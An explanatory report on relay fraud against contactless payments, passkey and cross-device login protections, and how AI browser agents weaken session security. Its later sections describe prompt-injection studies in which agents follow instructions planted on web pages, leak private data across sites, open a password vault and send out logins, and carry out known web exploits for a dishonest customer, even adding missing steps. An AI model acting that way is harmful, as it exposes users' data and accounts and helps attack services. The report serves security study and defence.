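Radu and colleagues designed L1RP, a protocol that keeps Mastercard's timed exchange of random numbers but moves it down to the level where timing is steady. The card then signs both numbers together with the proof of payment. In 30 trials of a prototype, the exchange took 1.116 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 0.0023 milliseconds, which the formula converts to about 345 metres. This small variation leaves very little time for a relay through ordinary phones. Radu and colleagues leave open whether specially built hardware could still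 relay the exchange in time.

Hofmeier and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the proposed relay protections are ineffective. That is accurate for Visa's proposal, but how well Mastercard's works depends on the card. Mastercard's check would have been weak with the card Radu and colleagues bought, and would have stopped phone relays with the one Boureanu and colleagues tested.

### Payments from a locked phone

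Hofmeier and colleagues list the cardholder's intent to pay among the things a card payment should guarantee. No protocol can test intent directly, so contactless payments instead require a PIN, fingerprint or face scan for larger amounts. They also require the card to be close to the terminal, because people rarely hold a card there unless they want to pay. A relay defeats this proximity check. Apple Pay normally asks for verification even for small amounts.

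In 2019 Apple began letting passengers pay at ticket gates without unlocking their iPhones. Radu and colleagues found that they could relay a payment from a locked iPhone to an ordinary shop terminal if the owner had set up a Visa card for this feature. The relay worked for every amount they tried, up to £1,000, at a time when British contactless cards needed a PIN above £45. With a Mastercard, it worked only at transport companies' terminals, because the card's signature covers the type of merchant.

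Visa's network already received the information it needed to reject these payments: a field showing whether the phone had verified its owner, and a code for the merchant's trade. Radu and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to confirm that comparing the two would stop such payments to shops. Apple said Visa should make the comparison. Visa said the problem affected only Apple Pay, so Apple was best placed to fix it, and that general fraud checks would catch repeated use. The researchers had made several large payments from the same card without being blocked. Neither company had introduced a fix when the paper went to press, and the researchers advised iPhone owners to turn the feature off for Visa cards.

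### Ten years after the specification

Mastercard's relay check entered the specification in 2016. In 2020, Boureanu and colleagues could get test cards but reported that nobody had deployed the protocol. In 2022, Radu and colleagues found no bank-issued card with the check and knew of no commercial terminal that used it. In April 2025, Hofmeier and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, relay protection was not yet available in cards or terminals.

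In 2026, some of the software that handles card payments is ready for the check. In July the document list of EMVCo, the consortium that maintains the standard, included version 2.12 of the Mastercard kernel, up from version 2.7 in 2018. Amadis's terminal software has the settings described above. SoFi's *Relay Resistance Protocol Data*, part of the documentation for a card-processing interface, describes a field for relay resistance data on Mastercard payments. None of these documents gives the share of cards or terminals that use the check, and a payment is protected only if both the card and the terminal use it.

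The low-level approach is being added to a broader standard. *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments*, by the L1RP researchers, reports that Mastercard and EMVCo accepted their design. The researchers' page *ISO/IEC Standardisation work* describes a project, led by Ioana Boureanu since 2022, to add relay protection to ISO/IEC 14443. Door passes, transport tickets and identity documents also rely on that standard, so they could use the protection too. The page lists the amendment as a draft international standard, with publication expected in 2026.

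EMVCo's newest kernel, C-8, also includes relay protection and is meant to eventually replace the others. In *When Less is More, the EMVCo C-8 Contactless Kernel* (2023), the Merchant Advisory Group expected the transition to take several years. Until then, terminals would have to run the new kernel alongside more than 20 existing ones.

Old technology stays on payment cards for a long time. Mastercard announced that it would remove the magnetic stripe, which is easy to copy, yet Hofmeier and colleagues still found it on cards in 2025. They also point out that a card company can profit from letting some bad payments through if stricter checks would turn away too many good ones. A relay check that makes some customers tap again adds a small cost at every till, and for years there was almost no recorded relay fraud to justify it.

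### The fraud arrives

Radu and colleagues cite a 2015 forensic study that found evidence of criminals copying a published laboratory attack on chip cards. This man-in-the-middle attack let someone pay with a card without knowing its PIN. Hofmeier and colleagues call it impractical because the wired equipment is hard to hide. The evidence that criminals used it anyway suggests some caution about expert opinion on what criminals will bother to do.

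The first publicly reported criminal attacks with relay malware took place in late 2023, mostly in Europe, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). That is more than 16 years after the payment in the British shop and seven years after Mastercard's check entered the specification. The early attackers modified a legitimate tool. Later, criminals began to sell relay malware as a service, which may have opened the fraud to people who couldn't build the malware themselves.

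From January to April 2026, Kaspersky's products blocked 35,600 attacks by this kind of malware on Android phones, almost three times the number in the same months of 2025 (just over 12,300). Nobody lost money in the blocked attacks, and the count excludes thefts that succeeded on phones without the software.

The figures also depend on who Kaspersky's customers are. Users in Russia encountered the threat most often, which may partly reflect where the company sells its software. The count can grow because there are more attacks, but also because more phones run the software or because it recognises more kinds of malware, and Kaspersky doesn't separate these effects. A threefold rise in a year is still decent evidence that the fraud is spreading, but it shows little about how much money is involved. The figures include no total for losses to compare with the £428 million that British banks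 lost to all card fraud in 2006.

### Why victims now tap their own cards

The attackers in the restaurant needed a doctored terminal, a waiter in on the plan, and an accomplice at the jeweller's at the right moment. Today the victim's phone can take the terminal's place, because it contains the same short-range radio, NFC. In the scheme Kaspersky calls direct NFC, fraudsters contact someone through a messaging app and persuade them to install what looks like a financial app. The app then asks the victim to confirm their identity by tapping their bank card on the phone and entering the PIN.

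The attackers never have to go near the victim or steal the card. A nearby card and a correct PIN are supposed to show that the owner intends to pay, but neither is reliable here. The owner taps the card and types the PIN to prove their identity, not knowing that this could lead to a payment. A timing check could still help if both the card and the terminal supported it, since a relay between phones adds tens of milliseconds.

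According to Kaspersky, a second scheme, reverse NFC, now appears to be more common. The victim again installs an app, but this time the phone presents the fraudsters' card. The fraudsters then persuade the victim to deposit money into a "secure account" at a cash machine, which credits the fraudsters instead. Sergey Golovanov, a security expert at Kaspersky, says these deposits are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because the victims make them themselves. A proximity check could at best reveal that the real card was somewhere else, but it would not address the deception that brought the victim to the machine.

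Kaspersky advises people to install apps only from official stores and never to follow a stranger's instructions at a cash machine. In 2007 Drimer and Murdoch hoped that a phone might show a diner the true price of the ring being charged to their card. In these frauds the phone instead shows the victim the fraudsters' version of the transaction, a risk Drimer and Murdoch had anticipated when they warned about malware.

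### The same gap for agents

Like the relay check, some of the defences proposed for AI agents, such as limited credentials and signed mandates, need support at both ends. Suppose the electricity company from the earlier example starts accepting a credential that limits an agent to one payment of 120 euros. Customers who use one risk less if somebody misuses their agent. But as long as the company also accepts an ordinary login from an unfamiliar machine, a fraudster can log in that way, and many honest agents will too. Most orders that agents place on the network of the fraud-prevention company Forter now go through stores' own pages, where a safeguard that exists only in a commerce protocol gives no protection.

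The liability problem from 2007 could also return. If customers must bear the loss whenever their own phone approved the login, the bank and the electricity company have little reason to close the older route.

A lack of reported fraud involving agents would not be very reassuring either. APACS had no cases of relay fraud to report in 2007, but 16 years later it had become a business. This may happen sooner with agents, because criminals already sell relay malware and some customers already routinely approve logins on distant machines.

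## Login specifications: what passkeys and cross-device rules check

In the restaurant fraud, the diner's card could not identify the terminal that was really asking for payment. A passkey login does identify the website asking for the login, because the passkey signs the site's address along with the rest of the login data. Specialists call this origin binding, and it defeats a common kind of relay on the web.

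### One login, step by step

Suppose the electricity company from the earlier example runs its website at supplier.example, and a customer has set up a passkey there. During set-up, the customer's phone, security key or password manager created a pair of keys. The company keeps the public key. The private key stays in the device or password manager, which specialists call the authenticator. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), from the consortium that sets the web's technical standards, defines how a login then works:

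1. The company's server sends the browser a challenge, a new random number (32 bytes long in the W3C's sample code).
2. The browser writes a short record called the client data. It contains the challenge, the type of operation and the address of the page that made the request. The page can't change that address.
3. The browser asks the authenticator for a passkey that belongs to supplier.example, and the authenticator asks the customer for a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN.
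4. The authenticator writes a record of its own, with a digest of the website's domain and a set of flags. One flag stands for user presence and another for user verification.
5. The authenticator signs both records: signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data)), where ‖ means "followed by" and SHA-256 is a function that reduces the client data to 32 bytes.
6. The server checks the signature with the stored public key, and checks that the challenge, the address and the flags are the ones it expects. It then usually sets a cookie, which keeps the customer logged in.

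By default, user verification is "preferred": the authenticator checks who the person is if it can, but the login goes ahead if it can't. Touching a security key that has no PIN is therefore enough. To confirm that the owner was there, a website has to require verification and then check the flag that shows it took place.

### A look-alike site in the middle

A criminal could set up supp1ier.example, with a digit in place of a letter, and lure the customer there. The fake site relays messages between the customer and the real company in real time. If the company relies on a password and a code sent by text message, the attack works because the customer enters both on the fake site and the real site accepts them.

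The relay fails with a passkey because the browser asks the authenticator for one that belongs to supp1ier.example, and there is none. Even if a faulty authenticator signed anyway, the client data would contain the look-alike's address and the company would reject the login. The criminal can't correct the address without invalidating the signature.

Even where a site supports passkeys, a criminal may still be able to ask the customer for a weaker login. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) searched the 100,000 most popular websites for passkey logins and found that the major services mostly offer passkeys alongside passwords and older second factors. Relay attacks therefore still work on any customer who logs in with those older methods.

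Origin binding also depends on the browser to report the site's address correctly, and someone who controls the browser can supply a false one. The W3C describes browsers and authenticators as enforcing the binding jointly.

The passkey signature made at login doesn't cover what happens afterward. To protect a logged-in session from misuse, FIDO Alliance (2022) guidance calls for transaction confirmation, in which the person confirms the particular transaction on the authenticator. This works only if the authenticator supports it and the website uses it.

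### What the flags are worth

The company's server cannot check directly whether a person was there. It receives two flags, and the signature shows only that whatever holds the private key set them. If software can make the key sign without a person, it can also produce a login that looks as if someone was present. Privacy Guides' *Multiple Flaws in Google's Synced Passkey Implementation* (August 2026) reported such a case. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had shown that an attacker could take over accounts without any action by the user, even though the accounts were protected by passkeys synced through Google.

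Attestation lets a website check what kind of device someone is using to register a passkey. The authenticator can send signed evidence of its type, and the website can refuse types it doesn't trust. This suits an employer that sends each new employee a security key and accepts no other. It is harder for an electricity company, whose customers use whatever phone they own.

Even when a website requires attestation, it receives information only about the authenticator, not about the browser that supplied the address. This gap matters most when the passkey and the browser are on different machines.

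### A passkey on the phone, a login on the laptop

The FIDO Alliance's *Proximity Exchange Protocol* (working draft, 17 July 2026) sets out how a phone and a laptop find each other when someone uses a passkey on the phone to log in on the laptop. It develops a method called hybrid transport, which is already part of the published passkey specifications. The draft has "no official standing" and may change.

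The laptop displays a QR code containing a public key and a random 16-byte secret, and starts listening for Bluetooth signals. When the customer scans the code, the phone broadcasts a short Bluetooth message, called the advert, encrypted with a key derived from the QR code's secret. The advert contains a new 10-byte random number and identifies the tunnel service, an internet server through which the two devices can exchange messages.

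The laptop decrypts the advert and connects to the phone through the tunnel service. Both devices derive an encryption key from the QR secret and the advert. The laptop must encrypt its first message with this key, so it can't continue if it never received the advert. An attacker who saw the QR code but not the advert would have to guess the random number, with a 1 in 2^80 chance of being right.

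The tunnel service is a relay, since it forwards genuine messages between two devices that may be on the same desk. It does no harm, because the devices encrypt their messages and separately use Bluetooth to check that they are near each other. The designers also kept the random number out of the service's connection identifier, so the service can't work out the number. After the first login, the laptop can contact the phone without a new QR code, but the phone still broadcasts a Bluetooth advert each time.

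The FIDO Alliance explains that without the Bluetooth advert, a website could display a QR code and persuade a visitor to scan it, and the visitor's phone would then log in a machine somewhere else. The advert means that the attacker needs control of a Bluetooth radio near the victim.

In a cross-device login, the phone is the verifier, and the laptop has to show that it received the phone's signal. The website takes no part in this check and receives the signature at the end.

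### Nearness without a clock

Unlike distance bounding, the Bluetooth check tests only whether a signal arrived. Risky Bulletin puts the range of this kind of Bluetooth at 70 to 100 metres, which is far enough to reach neighbouring homes or a café downstairs.

The protocol has no timing check that would detect forwarding. If a radio near the phone picked up the advert and passed it to a machine 1,000 km away, the signal would arrive at least 3.3 milliseconds late and would still be valid. The QR code can include the time, but only in whole seconds, which is too coarse to reveal the delay. Ultra-wideband radio, which can measure distance securely, appears in the draft only as a possible way to carry data.

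The Bluetooth check is still a large improvement for most people, because a criminal would have to be within 100 metres of each victim and so couldn't target a million people from one desk, as they can by email. Risky Bulletin also describes what seems to have been the first successful phishing attack on passkeys, by the security researcher Tobia Righi. It exploited a flaw in mobile browsers, which the browser makers fixed between October 2024 and February 2025. Even with the flaw, the attack needed a device within Bluetooth range of the victim.

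### Approvals obtained across devices

Many services let people connect a device without using a passkey or checking that the device is near their phone. For example, a television shows a short code or a QR code, and the viewer enters or scans it on their phone, logs in there and approves the connection. The service then gives the television access. The television and the phone never communicate directly, so the viewer has to judge whether the code came from the television in front of them.

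*Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* (Kasselman, Fett and Skokan), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in August 2026 as RFC 10027, describes an attack it calls cross-device consent phishing. In one example, an attacker starts the login on their own television and emails the login code to many people as a loyalty reward. Someone scans it, logs in on the streaming service's real page with every factor it requires, and agrees to add a "bonus" device. This gives the attacker's television access to the account without the attacker learning the password.

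A passkey gives no protection here if the customer uses it to log in on the real page. The address is correct, the gesture is real and the signature is valid, but the wrong device receives the access. The passkey signature doesn't cover which device that is.

Some of their other cases depend on a notification instead of a code. An administrator gets a stream of approval requests during the night and accidentally accepts one while trying to silence the phone. A caller posing as the bank builds trust by asking a customer to reject several fraudulent payments, then asks them to approve one that supposedly moves their money to safety.

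The document lists 17 countermeasures. Kasselman and colleagues don't rank them individually, but proximity is the only one singled out in their core advice, which is to include it wherever possible. The table also gives some of the others, with their stated limits.

| Countermeasure | What it does | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Makes it hard to send codes to people far away | The service can't measure distance itself, and attackers can fake a shared network or a position |
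| Trusted devices only | Stops an attacker from starting the request on any machine | An attacker may get hold of a trusted device or imitate one |
| Login before the request | Stops strangers from obtaining a code at all | The requesting device must support a secure login, which may make the second device unnecessary |
| Limited, short-lived access | Reduces the damage | The attack still succeeds |
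| Sender-constrained tokens (access tokens that work only with a particular key) | Make stolen access hard to sell | The attacker's own device can still use them |
| Clearer prompts and user education | Help people notice a request they didn't start | A careful attack can look genuine even to well-trained users |

How well a proximity check works depends on how the service tests proximity. Comparing IP addresses fails when the television is on home Wi-Fi and the phone is on a mobile network, and location lookups are unreliable near borders. Any rough location check would miss the attack in one of the examples, where a thief copies the QR code from one hire bicycle onto another only metres away in the same rack. The customer pays for the first bicycle, and the thief rides away on it.

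Kasselman and colleagues rank passkey login with the Bluetooth check first among the protocols. A method called CIBA is second. It has the service contact a phone that the customer registered earlier, so an attacker has to know whom to target. The code on the television, formally the device authorization grant, is last. They advise using it only where nothing else works, always with extra protection, and not for anything sensitive or valuable. A service can also use the passkey method to approve access for a television if the equipment allows it.

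### How fast the attack is growing

Criminals have quickly taken up the weakest of these methods. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw 1,380% more device-code phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the last six months of 2025, or almost 15 times as much. If Huntress compared totals, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold. ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026), a government warning from April, reports a 37-fold rise and at least 11 ready-made toolkits. The two figures presumably differ because different companies see different traffic, and neither measures losses.

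SecurityBrief's *Device code phishing surges across criminal toolkits* (2026) reports findings by the security company Proofpoint that the fraud mostly targets business accounts on Microsoft 365. Victims enter the attacker's code on Microsoft's real login page, so the long-standing advice to check the web address doesn't help. ThaiCERT advises organisations to switch off device code login if they don't need it.

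### The passkey bypass that failed

On 17 July 2025 the security company Expel reported that criminals had found a way to bypass passkeys. According to the original account, a phishing site captured the QR code from a real login page and showed it to the victim, who scanned it and let the attackers in. The Hacker News (2025) reported the claim and added that the method abused a legitimate feature and worked if nothing enforced the Bluetooth check.

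Eight days later, Expel withdrew the claim in *An important update (and apology) on our PoisonSeed blog* (2025). The attacker had obtained the victim's username and password and sent the victim a QR code, but logs from the login service, Okta, showed that every check after the password had failed and that the attacker never got access. A properly built cross-device login times out if the phone is not near the device that is logging in.

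In this incident, the Bluetooth check worked in a real attack after the attackers already had the password, so the best-known report of criminals defeating the check remotely is not evidence that they have done so. One incident can't show that every product enforces the check.

### Attackers within Bluetooth range

The draft concedes that its protection may not hold against an attacker with a radio near the victim. *Hybrid transport opt-out and ability for verifiable proof* (Kniep, October 2025) raised this problem with the W3C group responsible for the passkey standard. For companies that face high risks, Kniep asked that websites be able to refuse cross-device logins and get signed proof that a login was not cross-device.

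One participant, Firstyear, replied that attestation was the only viable option because it lets a website control which authenticators people use. Van Dijk (2025) disagreed, arguing that attestation increases trust in the authenticator, but resisting phishing requires trust in the browser's side of the connection. An attacker can trick someone into connecting a good authenticator to the wrong machine, and neither the authenticator nor the website can currently detect this because the messages look alike with and without an attack.

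Participants also disagreed about how much this matters. Lundberg (2025) argued that the group couldn't dismiss it as a case of a hacked computer, because the victim's computer hasn't been hacked. The victim has only visited a malicious website, which passkeys should make safe. Lundberg wanted the group to repair the method or drop it. A signal showing that the method was used would help only websites that updated their software to check for it, and existing security keys could never send one.

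Kuckuk (2025) doubted that the problem could be fixed, because a phishing page could probably imitate any extra confirmation step well enough to fool ordinary users. Kuckuk preferred to keep the method and let websites opt out, since most services don't have to worry about attackers who turn up in person and the method is very convenient for signing in on a television. Van Dijk wrote that the design deliberately gives up a little security for usability, since an attacker has to be near the victim and can't attack from anywhere on the internet.

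By May 2026 the group had found no way to make the method immune to local attacks, according to Satragno (2026). Satragno noted that someone could also be persuaded to plug a security key into a criminal's machine, and that people who install such machines in public places risk prison. On this view, the standard shouldn't try to cover attackers who are physically present. That is reasonable for a household's electricity account, but less so for an administrator whose login gives access to a whole company, the case Kniep had raised.

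### Signing in through a machine in a data centre

A customer who uses a remote browser knowingly enters the arrangement that these rules try to prevent.

Suppose the remote browser opens the electricity company's login page and the customer chooses to use a passkey on their phone. The QR code appears in the live picture on the customer's screen, where the phone can scan it. But the machine in the data centre can't receive the phone's Bluetooth signal, so the login should time out, as it did for the attacker in the Expel case.

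People already have the same problem with remote desktops, where they control a distant computer from their own. Kumar, Dixon and Jamal explain in *WebAuthn remoteClientDataJSON Extension* that passkeys fail there because the website is open on the distant computer while the passkey is with the user. The user's local browser writes the address of the remote-desktop service into the client data, so the signature doesn't match the website's address.

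Their solution lets the remote-desktop service give the local browser a finished client data record that already contains the website's address. The local browser passes the record to the authenticator unchanged. It skips its usual check that the passkey's domain fits the address and trusts the service to have made that check. A browser may therefore give a service permission to do this only if the user or an administrator has named that service, and never to all services at once. Kumar and colleagues call this permission the primary defence.

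There is still no settled way for the browser to tell people that their passkey is logging in a remote machine. In April, Chromestatus (2026) announced in *Intent to Prototype* a prototype for Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome and Edge are built. Unit 42, which built its own version, later noted that no browser on the market had the standard feature yet. It also found that older Windows servers send only the 32-byte digest of the client data, so the user's local browser can't read the address it is helping to sign.

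The proposal does not address AI agents, but a remote browser for an agent has the same layout, and its provider could use the same route. The table shows what would remain of each check in that case.

| Check | On the customer's own laptop | Through a remote browser |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The answer is new | The same |
| Website address | The customer's browser wrote it | The remote machine wrote it |
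| Presence and verification | The customer made the gesture | The same, if the passkey is still with the customer |
| Bluetooth nearness | The phone is near the machine that gets access | The phone is near the customer's own computer, and the access goes elsewhere |
| Attestation | The authenticator is of a known kind | The same, with no information about the remote machine |

The checks in the rows about the customer remain reliable. But the address check, which stops look-alike sites, and the nearness check, which stops distant attackers, now depend on the honesty of whoever runs the remote machine.

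### What providers promise

Most remote browsers rely on simpler logins. *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* (2026), a survey of nine products' documentation, finds that several products let the user take over the live view of the browser, type the password or complete the second factor, and hand control back to the agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work has a secure sign-in form that sends the username and password straight to the cloud browser. OpenAI states that the model cannot see them.

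Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, describes a feature that the password manager 1Password built with Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents. When the agent reports that it needs a login, 1Password finds the right one and asks the person to approve it. 1Password then sends the login through an encrypted channel from the person's device to its extension in the remote browser. By default, 1Password sends nothing without a person's approval, and the password never enters the text that the model processes. Without such a feature, Wang writes, people paste passwords into the agent's instructions, from where they can spread into logs.

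These are the companies' own descriptions, and they deal with a real danger. Someone can plant a request for the password on a web page, but a model that has never seen the password can't repeat it. An encrypted channel protects the password only as far as the remote browser, which has to decrypt it to fill in the form. The user's approval covers the release of the password, but it doesn't settle what the agent may do in the logged-in session that follows.

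Providers handle that session differently. According to the survey, Devin, a coding agent, can save a login, without the password, for a whole team to share. Browser Use Cloud uploads the user's entire browser profile, including saved passwords. Grok Bot keeps one cloud computer for all of a user's bots, and its documentation warns against treating separate bots as a security boundary.

Other products avoid the issue by running the browser on the user's own computer, as Edge and Perplexity's Comet do. Anthropic's Cowork runs the agent in the cloud but shows web pages in an app on the user's desktop. It imports existing logins one site at a time, with banks and email unticked by default. In these products, the browser that writes the address is the user's own, so the Bluetooth check works as its designers intended.

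Where the browser runs may also matter in court. The survey describes a dispute in which Amazon accused Perplexity of unauthorised access through Comet. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an injunction against Perplexity, finding it unlikely to be liable because users were making the requests themselves, from their own devices. According to the survey, the facts would probably support the opposite conclusion for a browser running in a provider's cloud.

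### What the electricity company can see

A company that uses passwords receives the correct password, and perhaps the correct code, whether the customer signs in through a provider's remote browser or a criminal's machine. If the company uses passkeys through a forwarding service that the customer's browser trusts, it receives a fresh signature, the right address and the right flags in both cases.

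Van Dijk's observation about cross-device logins also applies here. The messages are the same, so examining them more carefully won't help. The remote-desktop proposal is designed to make the signed record identical to the one the remote machine would have produced by itself. It returns a marker showing that the feature was used, but the passkey's signature doesn't cover that marker.

The company could also check whether a login comes from a data centre's internet address or from a city the customer has never visited. Kasselman and colleagues recommend comparing locations, which would catch some criminals. But it would also flag every legitimate remote browser, and a criminal can rent a machine in the same data centre.

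The login specifications don't settle how to treat a customer who willingly lets an agent log in, because they leave out of scope users who cooperate with the party at the other end. According to the specifications, a cooperating user can hand over hardware keys or install equipment that forwards radio signals past a proximity check. This exclusion is meant for accomplices, as in terrorist fraud, and login standards have no way to record that a customer is cooperating for a harmless reason. To recognise an agent, the company needs something the agent presents under its own name, such as a delegated credential.

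## Tests of agents inside a signed-in session

An agent that works in the customer's own browser does not need to log in, because the customer already has. When the customer logs in, the website gives the browser a session secret, usually in a cookie, and the browser attaches it to every later request. The website treats any request with that secret as coming from the customer.

*Session Management*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, explains that services use this design because people who have to log in again at every step look for workarounds. Services therefore ask for a new login only from time to time, to confirm that the customer hasn't walked away without logging out. At the middle of its three assurance levels, NIST recommends a new login after at most 24 hours, or after an hour without activity.

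Suppose a customer logs in to the electricity company's site at 9:00 with a passkey and a fingerprint, asks the agent to pay the 120-euro bill, and leaves the room. The agent pays at 9:04. It then reads a page where an attacker has planted an instruction to change the bank account to which the company sends refunds, and at 9:06 it makes the change. The company's records show a correct login and two requests with the right cookie from the right computer, but the customer asked only for the payment and saw neither request. The attacker didn't have to relay the login, because the company relied on the 9:00 fingerprint for both requests.

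The agent also undermines the inactivity limit, because any activity resets the clock. An agent that loads a page every 50 minutes can keep the session open until 9:00 the next day while the customer is away. NIST already forbids services from treating an access token, which lets an app act for a customer, as a sign that the customer is present. Once an agent shares the browser, a cookie isn't a reliable sign of that either.

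Some newer systems tie the session to a key stored on the customer's device, so a thief can't use a copied cookie on another device. This doesn't affect an agent that works in the browser on the customer's own device.

### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Logged-in sessions are reasonably safe in an ordinary browser because of the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a page's address. The browser stops scripts from one origin from reading pages from another, so a customer can have a malicious page open next to their electricity account without harm. The policy doesn't stop a person or an agent from copying an account number from one tab to another, and an agent may do so because it is following instructions on a page.

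In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested the agents in seven browsers in January and February 2026. They put facts about an invented person called Alice on harmless test pages on two domains, and asked each agent about them. The table shows some of the results. A frame is a page embedded in another page, as adverts often are.

| Browser agent | Reads frames from another site | Reads a hidden password the user has typed | Types into a page when the user asks | Types into a page when the page asks |
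|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | No | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

All seven agents had access to pages as the logged-in user sees them, although Atlas in Agent Mode needed a setting switched on first. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page, because it is a browser extension with access to every site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this the most dangerous ability they found.

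Two University of Washington researchers demonstrated a complete theft of data across sites only on Atlas in Agent Mode. When they asked the agent to summarise a page, it copied text from one site into a form that sent the text to another. This worked whether the malicious page was the outer page or the one embedded in a frame. A malicious frame is the more realistic threat, because sites with private data usually don't allow other sites to embed them. The university compares it to an advert on an email site that steals information from the user's emails.

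Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the abilities the attack needs, but refused to follow the simple instructions planted by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who didn't try more sophisticated ones. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection.

A "no" in the table can come from the browser's design or from the model's training. Firefox sends the model only the text of the outer page, so no instruction could make the model reveal the contents of a frame. When Claude or Gemini doesn't follow an instruction on a page, that protection comes from training, and a better-written instruction might get past it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in browsers that rely on the model's training, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection.

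In tests, Comet showed one weakness that needs no prompt injection. It could list all the animals Alice likes by combining pages it had read on different sites. If it had once read a phishing page with a false phone number for a user's bank, it might later give that number as the real one.

### How often the separation fails

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often agents in five browsers, including Atlas and Comet, leaked data between sites. In each run, the agent first did a task with invented private data on one site, such as a bank or a pharmacy. It then did an ordinary task on a second site, such as a forum, where the researchers had planted instructions. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second site.

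By the researchers' figures, Atlas leaked in 99 of 150 runs, including 9 of the 15 that began on a bank's page. They had to run Atlas by hand, only three times for each pair of sites, so the differences between pairs mean little. They ran the open-source browser BrowserOS 100 times per pair. With the model GPT-5.4 and hand-written instructions, BrowserOS's leak rate ranged from 3% to 100% across pairs.

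Some leaks happened without an attacker. When the user asked BrowserOS to summarise a page containing a frame from another site and write the summary into that page, the agent copied the private data from the frame every time. Nothing leaked when the agent visited two separate pages with no planted instructions.

*PerplexedBrowser*, from the security company Zenity, demonstrates two attacks on Comet that did not involve breaking a login. In the first, Comet read a calendar invitation, opened the 1Password vault the user was already signed in to, and sent a stored login to the researchers. In the second, it changed the vault's password and sent the researchers what they needed to take over the account.

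Zenity reported the attack to Perplexity and 1Password in November 2025. Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions, made Comet stricter about asking before sensitive actions, and let users block the agent on chosen sites. 1Password added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask before filling in a password. The attack would have failed with both options on, but users have to turn them on themselves.

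In *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, Horne (2026) reports a June test by the security company LayerX in which all six AI browser tools leaked data. Most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem.

The leak rates measure how often an attack works once an agent has reached a page that an attacker prepared. A customer's everyday risk also depends on how many such pages exist and how often agents visit them, which none of these tests measured. The results also go out of date quickly, because an update could raise or lower any of these rates. Around the time of the Washington tests, Google gave Gemini the ability to fill in forms, and Atlas outside Agent Mode, which had sometimes included text from frames in earlier trials, stopped doing so.

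### Separating the agent's controls from web pages

Browsers also run different websites in separate processes, so that an attacker who exploits a bug on one page can't easily reach the others. Many agentic browsers extend this idea by giving the agent its own control process, which receives the user's instructions and communicates with the model. Pages run in other processes and exchange messages with the control process.

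In *Site Isolation is Dead* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two open-source browsers and seven Chrome extensions built this way. All nine were vulnerable to an attacker who had already taken over the process that displayed a malicious page. In eight of them, the attacker could send instructions that the control process accepted as the user's. WebPilot was the exception because it can do little beyond summarising pages. The researchers could also read data that the agents had stored, such as chat histories and keys to the model service.

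An attacker needs a serious browser bug to take over a page's process. Lee and colleagues count, on average, at least one such bug in Chrome every two months from 2023 to 2025. In an ordinary browser, the attacker would then need a second, much harder exploit to reach other sites. Here the attacker can reach them through the agent, because it is designed to act across sites.

The main fix is for the control process to check where each instruction came from. The browser's main process labels every message with its true origin, and a hijacked page can't change the label. Passkey logins protect the site's address in the same way. Lee and colleagues also advise developers to keep stored data out of reach of the processes that display pages. BrowserOS changed its design after their report, but the researchers found that a malicious page could send instructions to the new version without exploiting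 any browser bug.

Checking the sender doesn't help if the control process itself passes a page's text to the model and the model follows instructions in it. To address this, Lee and colleagues kept web pages from the part of the agent that makes the plan and added a second model that compares each proposed action with the plan and the user's request. They then tested two agents with 100 planted instructions each.

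| Agent | Attacks that worked, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS | 89%, then 0% | 20%, then 14% |
| Nanobrowser | 52%, then 0% | 27%, then 29% |

Removing web pages from the planning step blocked 85 of the 100 attempts in BrowserOS, and the second model caught the other 15. With no successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. The planted instructions asked for only one action each, because longer ones had failed even without the safeguards. Lee and colleagues had adapted the instructions to the agents' original defences, and an attacker who adapted them to the new ones might do better. Both agents also failed most of their ordinary tasks, so it is uncertain how much the safeguards would hinder a more capable agent.

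### When the customer is the attacker

*The Agent in the Middle* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the attacker is a dishonest customer using an agent against a service with known security flaws, rather than a stranger misleading someone else's agent. The agent might refuse to help, or rewrite the request in a way that makes it harmless.

An October 2026 study covers 44 documented flaws in twelve families of web software. The researchers tried each attack on the ordinary web interface, then with a script that called the functions a service might offer to agents, and finally by asking an agent to use the same functions. Comparing each result with the one before separates the effect of the interface from the effect of the agent. The researchers separately checked the service's data or output to see whether the attack had worked. The agent had five attempts at each request.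 The table shows the results for Claude Code with an interface that offers one function per business task.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| The interface lacked something the attack needed | 4 |
| The agent carried out the attack unchanged | 35 |
| The agent changed a detail and the attack still worked | 4 |
| The agent supplied steps the attacker had left out | 1 |
| The agent refused or made the attack harmless | 0 |

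The last successful case exploited a flaw in a training application that let a customer get a refund without returning the goods. The attacker asked only for the final step, which would have achieved nothing alone. The agent first looked up the order and opened a return, and the refund went through.

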